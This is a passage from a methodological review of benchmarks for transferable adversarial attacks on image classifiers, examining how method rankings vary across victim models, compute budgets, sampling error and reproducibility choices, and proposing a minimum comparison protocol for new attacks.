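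The best combination of method and surrogate did change. LinBP on ConvNeXt-B moved from a close second to first, while SE on DeiT-B fell from first to fifth, also behind SGM on Swin-B, SGM on ConvNeXt-B and PNA on Swin-B. Li and colleagues attribute this to a slight change in the types of victim model. The new set includes a larger ConvNeXt, which might favour a ConvNeXt surrogate, but it also includes a larger DeiT.

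Adversarially trained victims change the order far more. For the same nine set-ups, the correlation with results on the original victims falls to 0.13, largely because RFA and DRA move from near the bottom to the top. The other seven set-ups all leave accuracy between 93.0% and 94.8%, so their order means little.

### Which advantages hold across victims?

The basic conclusions about gradient updates hold best. In 2026, momentum beat I-FGSM on all 12 models other than the surrogate, and VT beat momentum on all 12, although some leads on defended models are within sampling error. It is less certain which of the newest optimizers is best. MEF leads on convolutional networks and transformers, but PGN ties with it on DiffPure.

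Among input transformations, OPS ranks first on all 12 models. DI's lead in the equal-copies test is almost as stable. That lead also holds against the NRP and PubDef defences, but VT beats DI against DiffPure, 19.1% to 16.1%.

FIA and NAA still outperform the older feature attacks when the defence is PubDef or DiffPure, but ILA beats both when it is NRP. The results for modified surrogates depend on both the method and the victim. DRA beats the other ResNet-50-based methods on 11 of the 12 models in the 2026 benchmark and trails BPA by 0.1 points on VGG-16. But DRA helps only against adversarially trained victims when used with TA-Bench's strong back-end at 8/255.

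Generators' performance varies more with the victim than that of other attacks. LTP, the best generator in 2026, beats the input transformation L2T by 99.0% to 93.3% on convolutional victims and roughly ties with it on transformers (78.9% against 79.6%). On the five defences, LTP averages 52.7% and L2T 59.2%, but LTP leads by 12 points against HGD, a denoising network, and trails by 16 against DiffPure.

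## How far can the re-evaluations themselves be trusted?

Most of the large gaps the re-evaluations report look reliable, but many of the small ones don't. The benchmarks fixed several unfair practices in the original papers, but their own choices about computation, settings and code can change how the methods rank.

### Fixed iterations, unequal cost

Wang and colleagues give every optimizer the same number of iterations but not the same number of gradients, so their ranking partly reflects how much computation each optimizer uses. The 11 optimizers that beat variance tuning (VT) all average or search over several gradients in each iteration, while those that compute only one or two score at most 44.7%. Computation can't explain the whole ranking, as MEF's lead over VT showed.

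The ten-iteration limit also favours attacks that converge quickly. Wang and colleagues conclude that faster-converging optimizers transfer better, but stopping every attack early would produce that pattern even if slower ones eventually caught up. Zhao and colleagues found that input transformations, feature attacks and modified surrogates were still improving after ten iterations. They ran these without momentum, though, and the 2026 benchmark adds momentum to most methods, which should make them converge faster.

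TransferAttackEval matches settings within a family of attacks but not between families. It gives momentum attacks ten gradients per image and input transformations 250. Its comparison of DI with VT, which belong to the same family, is therefore fair, but its conclusion that generators and some redesigned surrogates beat nearly everything else rests on comparisons that aren't matched for computation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that those attacks need extra computation and data.

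The ranking of transformation attacks may depend on how many copies they use per iteration, even when every attack uses the same number. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran several of these attacks with between 10 and 101 copies per iteration in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. More copies generally helped, but some methods gained more than others, so a ranking measured with five copies may not hold with 100.

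### What TA-Bench tuned

The added methods had an advantage over TA-Bench's strong back-end, because Li and colleagues tuned many of them but not the back-end's transformations. They also tuned the added methods unequally, choosing a layer for seven, including FIA, NAA and LinBP, and a decay factor for SGM, but keeping the published settings for TAP, FDA, SE and PNA.

The layers chosen for FIA help explain its poor result. On ViT-B, FIA worked best at the second of the 12 blocks with I-FGSM, but at the last block with the strong back-end. The search with the strong back-end picked the last block or stage for seven of the ten surrogates. A feature attack on the last block is close to an ordinary attack on the class scores. Because the search so often ended at the edge of its range, the best setting may lie beyond it, which here would mean leaving FIA out.

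The back-end also had an advantage, because Li and colleagues picked it from a large set of combinations using the same ten models as in their main results, and the best of many candidates usually looks slightly better than it is. The 15 extra victims provide a check. The table shows how much each attack lowered the victims' accuracy compared with I-FGSM, in percentage points. The first three rows are averages over ten surrogates, and RFA uses ResNet-50.

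| Attack | Original victims | 15 new victims | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong back-end | 49.2 | 40.7 | 83% |
| FIA on I-FGSM | 11.5 | 9.8 | 85% |
| NAA on I-FGSM | 18.9 | 14.1 | 74% |
| RFA on I-FGSM | 40.3 | 26.0 | 65% |

The back-end kept about as much of its gain as FIA and more than NAA or RFA, so its strength probably owes little to how Li and colleagues selected it. Both tests used the same surrogates, so the check doesn't show how well the back-end works on a new one.

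### Gaps too small to interpret

The largest standard deviation in TransferAttackEval's repeated runs was 1.3 percentage points. With that much variation, single runs of two equally good attacks could differ by as much as 3.6 points by chance (95% limit, 1.96 × √2 × 1.3).

The choice of images adds further error. When two attacks use the same images, what matters is how often only one of them succeeds. If that happens on a share $d$ of $n$ images, and the success rates differ by $\Delta$, the 95% margin for the difference is about

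$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

Suppose one attack succeeds on 60% of 1,000 images and another on 58%, and their results differ on 10% of the images. The 95% margin of error on the gap is then 2.0 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 images it falls to 0.9. The benchmarks' tables don't report how often two attacks' results differ, so readers can't work out the exact margins. Averaging over a dozen victim models reduces the error, but by less than it would if each model were tested on different images.

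These gaps are too small to support a ranking:

| Comparison | Images | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, NI and PI in TA-Bench's strong back-end | 5,000 | 0.04 |
| Strong back-end with and without NAA | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| LinBP and SGM, 2026 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Logit and Logit Margin, targeted, 2026 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| AdaEA and a plain average of surrogates, 2026 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Admix and DI on Google Cloud Vision | 100 | 2 |

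The 11-point gap between momentum and I-FGSM in 2026 and OPS's 15-point lead over L2T are much too large to be sampling error. But the size of OPS's lead doesn't make its comparison with L2T fair in terms of compute.

TA-Bench also contains an accidental repeat. Li and colleagues report results for the strong back-end twice under a cap on the total size of the perturbation, once in the search for the best combination and once in the comparison with other methods. The victims' average accuracy was 55.61% in one and 55.46% in the other. For individual surrogates, the two results differ by up to 1.4 points. In the search, momentum, NI and PI differ by only 0.15 points, which is the same as the gap between the back-end's two averages.

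I-FGSM also appears twice, at 92.31% and 92.61%. It involves no randomness here, and its second figure is higher for all ten surrogates, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A small change in settings or software between the two experiments seems more likely.

No benchmark measures how much an attack's results depend on the particular training run that produced the surrogate. Retraining ResNet-50 from a different random start would produce a somewhat different network, and an attack might work better with one copy than the other. TA-Bench's ten surrogates show how results vary between networks, but not between training runs of the same network.

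### Weights, image files and code

"ResNet-50" can refer to several sets of weights. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, the library that supplies many of the models used in this research, now offers ResNets trained with stronger data augmentation, which makes them more robust. They recommend torchvision's "DEFAULT" weights, but that setting loads whichever weights the library's maintainers currently consider best, so the same code could load different weights in a few years. Naming the exact version would make results easier to reproduce.

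Wang and colleagues also recommend saving adversarial images before testing them. Many papers pass them straight from memory to the victim model, with fractional colour values that an ordinary image file can't store. With a step of 1.6 levels, a pixel that starts at 100 moves to 101.6, which becomes 102 in the file. This rounding should matter little for most attacks with a budget of 16 levels. It matters more for methods that move some pixels by less than half a level, because saving the image erases those changes. TA-Bench mostly avoids the problem under its per-pixel cap, since each sign step there is exactly one level.

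The recommendation allows either PNG or JPEG. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, but JPEG discards fine detail, which could weaken noisy perturbations more than smooth ones, and it can push pixels beyond the budget. Researchers who use different formats could therefore get different rankings.

The benchmarks often test versions of an attack that differ from the published ones. TransferAttackEval, for example, uses stripped-down attacks, and TA-Bench uses single-copy versions of SI and Admix. These changes make it easier to see what an idea contributes, but a poor score for the idea alone does not necessarily mean that the complete attack its authors recommended would also do poorly. For generators and retrained surrogates, Li and colleagues downloaded the original researchers' models, which leaves less room for such differences.

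### Do the benchmark authors' own methods win?

Members of the TA-Bench team developed LinBP, ILA++ and MoreBayesian. Of these, only MoreBayesian does consistently well in their benchmark, where it is the best retraining method on the strong back-end for undefended victims. Other researchers also got strong results with it in BlackboxBench and the 2026 ensemble test, which supports the TA-Bench result.

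The other two methods, ILA++ and LinBP, did much less well. ILA++'s small gain on the strong back-end disappeared on the new victim models, and in 2026 ILA++ scored below plain momentum, at 36.8% against 38.3%. LinBP made the average worse, despite its success with ConvNeXt-B. Li and colleagues also tuned the layer for FIA and NAA, which came from other groups, so they didn't tune only their own methods.

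Xiaosen Wang, the 2026 benchmark's lead author, also led the work on VT and Admix, but VT ranks only 12th of the 27 optimizers and Admix only 12th of the 19 input transformations. PGN, which ranks second among the optimizers, comes from a paper led by the benchmark's second author, Zhijin Ge. But the top-ranked optimizer, MEF, and the top-ranked input transformation, OPS, come from other groups.

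Evaluators' stake in their own methods could also affect their choice of protocol. Fixing the number of iterations rather than the number of gradient computations lets VT and Admix keep the advantage of averaging several copies, and Wang and colleagues compare optimizers that compute fewer gradients against VT and find that they fall short. The less favourable findings about VT and Admix come from other groups, who either gave competing methods the same number of copies or built a control for VT. This doesn't show that Wang and colleagues intended to favour their own work, since a ten-iteration limit was already common, but a ranking is more convincing when groups with different interests reproduce it.

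None of the 23 attacks in TransferAttackEval appears to come from the team that ran it. By contrast, Zhao's earlier re-evaluation of targeted attacks proposed the logit loss that came out ahead in its own comparison.

### Redundant or ineffective?

A method whose gain disappears on the strong back-end might still work well alone. Checking this requires results with neither component, with each component alone, and with both together, and TA-Bench reports all four. The table gives the victim models' accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

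| Method and setting | I-FGSM | Method on I-FGSM | Strong back-end | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAA, ten surrogates, 8/255 | 91.58% | 72.65% | 42.42% | 42.60% |
| FIA, ten surrogates, 8/255 | 91.58% | 80.07% | 42.42% | 54.14% |
| DRA, ResNet-50, 16/255 | 76.99% | 13.43% | 15.30% | 14.66% |
| SGM, EfficientNetV2-M, 8/255 | 95.46% | 79.64% | 52.98% | 27.82% |

On average, NAA adds nothing to the back-end, while the back-end improves NAA by 30 points. Adding FIA weakens the back-end. SGM complements the back-end, improving it more than it improves I-FGSM.

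Once an attacker has either DRA or the back-end, adding the other gains almost nothing. If DRA had been the standard base attack, the same test would have made the four transformations look useless. A lack of room for improvement doesn't fully explain this result, because RFA reached 9.67% with the same back-end and budget.

The practical argument for the strong back-end test is that an attacker has little reason to leave the back-end out, since it needs no training and only one gradient per iteration. If a new component doesn't improve the back-end, the attacker doesn't need that component, however well it performs on I-FGSM.

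But the test provides much weaker evidence about why a method works. NAA is based on the idea that networks share the features that matter most to a decision. Random transformations might also damage those features, and NAA's gain would then vanish even if that idea were right. Researchers could check this by measuring how much the back-end alone changes the features that NAA marks as important.

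The result for a method also depends on what the back-end contains. TA-Bench's version drops half of the perturbation's patches in every iteration, which could hurt a method that relies on coordinated changes across the image. Repeating the test with each transformation removed in turn would show whether a method overlaps with the whole combination or conflicts with one transformation. If a method fails on one strong back-end, that is good evidence against adding it to that back-end, but weaker evidence against the idea behind it.

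### What newer papers compare

Liu, Ye and colleagues follow much of the re-evaluations' advice in the July 2026 version of their paper. Their attack, FRO, stretches and shrinks parts of the image and then changes its perspective. In the main comparison, every transformation attack averages over 21 copies in each of ten iterations. They take DeCoWA, SIA, SID and OPS unmodified from the TransferAttack library and exclude the surrogate's own score from the average scores.

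The tests covered 10, 17, 26, 37 and 101 copies as well as the main setting of 21, and OPS can match each number exactly. For example, four noise samples with five chains of operations each, plus the original image, make 21. OPS therefore uses about 210 gradients per image in the main comparison, and FRO still has the best result in 31 of the 51 surrogate-victim combinations. This is better evidence for FRO than a comparison at each method's default settings would have been.

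The comparison leaves out DI with 21 copies, even though DI did best in TransferAttackEval's equal-copies test. It uses plain momentum as the base attack. It also uses a single random seed, so differences such as 98.8% against 99.0% on ResNet-18 aren't meaningful. Sharing a library stops authors from weakening rival attacks, deliberately or not, but any mistake in it affects every paper that uses it.

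In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) also change the image's perspective by moving its four corners at random, and they average the gradients of several copies. They note that L2T and OPS usually need much more computation than attacks that use one kind of transformation. That is fair for the default settings, but the amount of computation OPS uses is adjustable, as the FRO comparison shows.

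In one of their tests, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the transformer ConViT as the victim, momentum succeeded on 13.7% of images and the perspective attack on 49.3%. That gap of about 36 points includes the benefit of averaging varied copies as well as the effect of the new transformation. Affine transformations, such as rotation, scaling and shearing, are a closer comparison, and they reached 41.3%. Two versions of flexible warping did worse, at 23.0% and 37.5%. The change of perspective itself therefore seems to add about eight points in this test.

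*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which proposes an optimizer called AFA, improves on the "New+Old vs. Old" comparison by combining older transformations with rival optimizers as well as with AFA. Readers can therefore see whether AFA works better with those transformations than the alternatives do. The test covers three ordinary and three adversarially trained victim models, a narrow set by the benchmarks' standards. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) covers more than 30 victims across classification and segmentation (labelling each pixel of an image). Testing more victims makes a result more general, but it doesn't correct for a weak baseline or unequal computation.

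Two evaluations since February 2026 cover a wider range of perturbation budgets. In the July 2026 tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the strongest untargeted attack averaged 71.9% success at 16/255, but the best average at 4/255 was only 14.3%. The main benchmarks use 8/255 or 16/255, so their success rates are a poor guide to how attacks perform with smaller perturbations. Budget also affects the results for PubDef, which Zhao and colleagues attacked at 16/255, four times the budget in the original PubDef paper.

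*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tests seven attacks on medical-imaging models at five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The attacks are FGSM, PGD, I-FGSM, momentum, NI, VT and an ensemble from one architecture family. The tests are useful for studying how transfer changes with the budget in a new field, but they leave out newer methods such as OPS and MEF, so they can't show whether those methods keep their lead on medical images.

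### A minimum comparison for a new attack

A new component can be tested convincingly without comparing it to 100 rival methods. For an input transformation, four versions of the attack would be enough: the base attack alone, and the base attack with the new transformation, with the best earlier transformation, and with DI. If the new method averages several copies, the other versions should too. For an optimizer or another method that averages gradients, a control without the new idea would replace DI.

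The remaining choices could be:

- **Base attacks:** momentum and a strong back-end, so that readers can tell redundancy from failure.
- **Cost:** 200 gradients per image for every version, with any training or extra networks reported separately. Authors would choose each version's split between iterations and copies on separate images, then publish a curve of success against iterations.
- **Models:** ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and DeiT-B as surrogates. The victims would include older and newer convolutional networks, transformers, an adversarially trained model and DiffPure, with none of them used for tuning.
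- **Budgets:** 8/255 and 16/255, with the images saved as PNG files and passed through each victim's normal processing.
- **Reporting:** results for each victim, without the surrogate, and a 95% interval for the difference between the new method and its closest rival.

For the same amount of computation, running an attack once on each of 5,000 images is better than running it five times on each of 1,000, provided each image gets its own random draws. Both average out the attack's randomness equally well, but the larger set greatly reduces the error from the choice of images. A few repeated runs on a smaller set would still be useful for catching faults in the code.

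Four versions, two base attacks, three surrogates and two budgets make 48 set-ups. Running each on 5,000 images, with 200 gradients per image, takes 48 million gradient evaluations, or about 38 passes through ImageNet's training set. Training a ResNet-50 from scratch typically takes around 90 passes.
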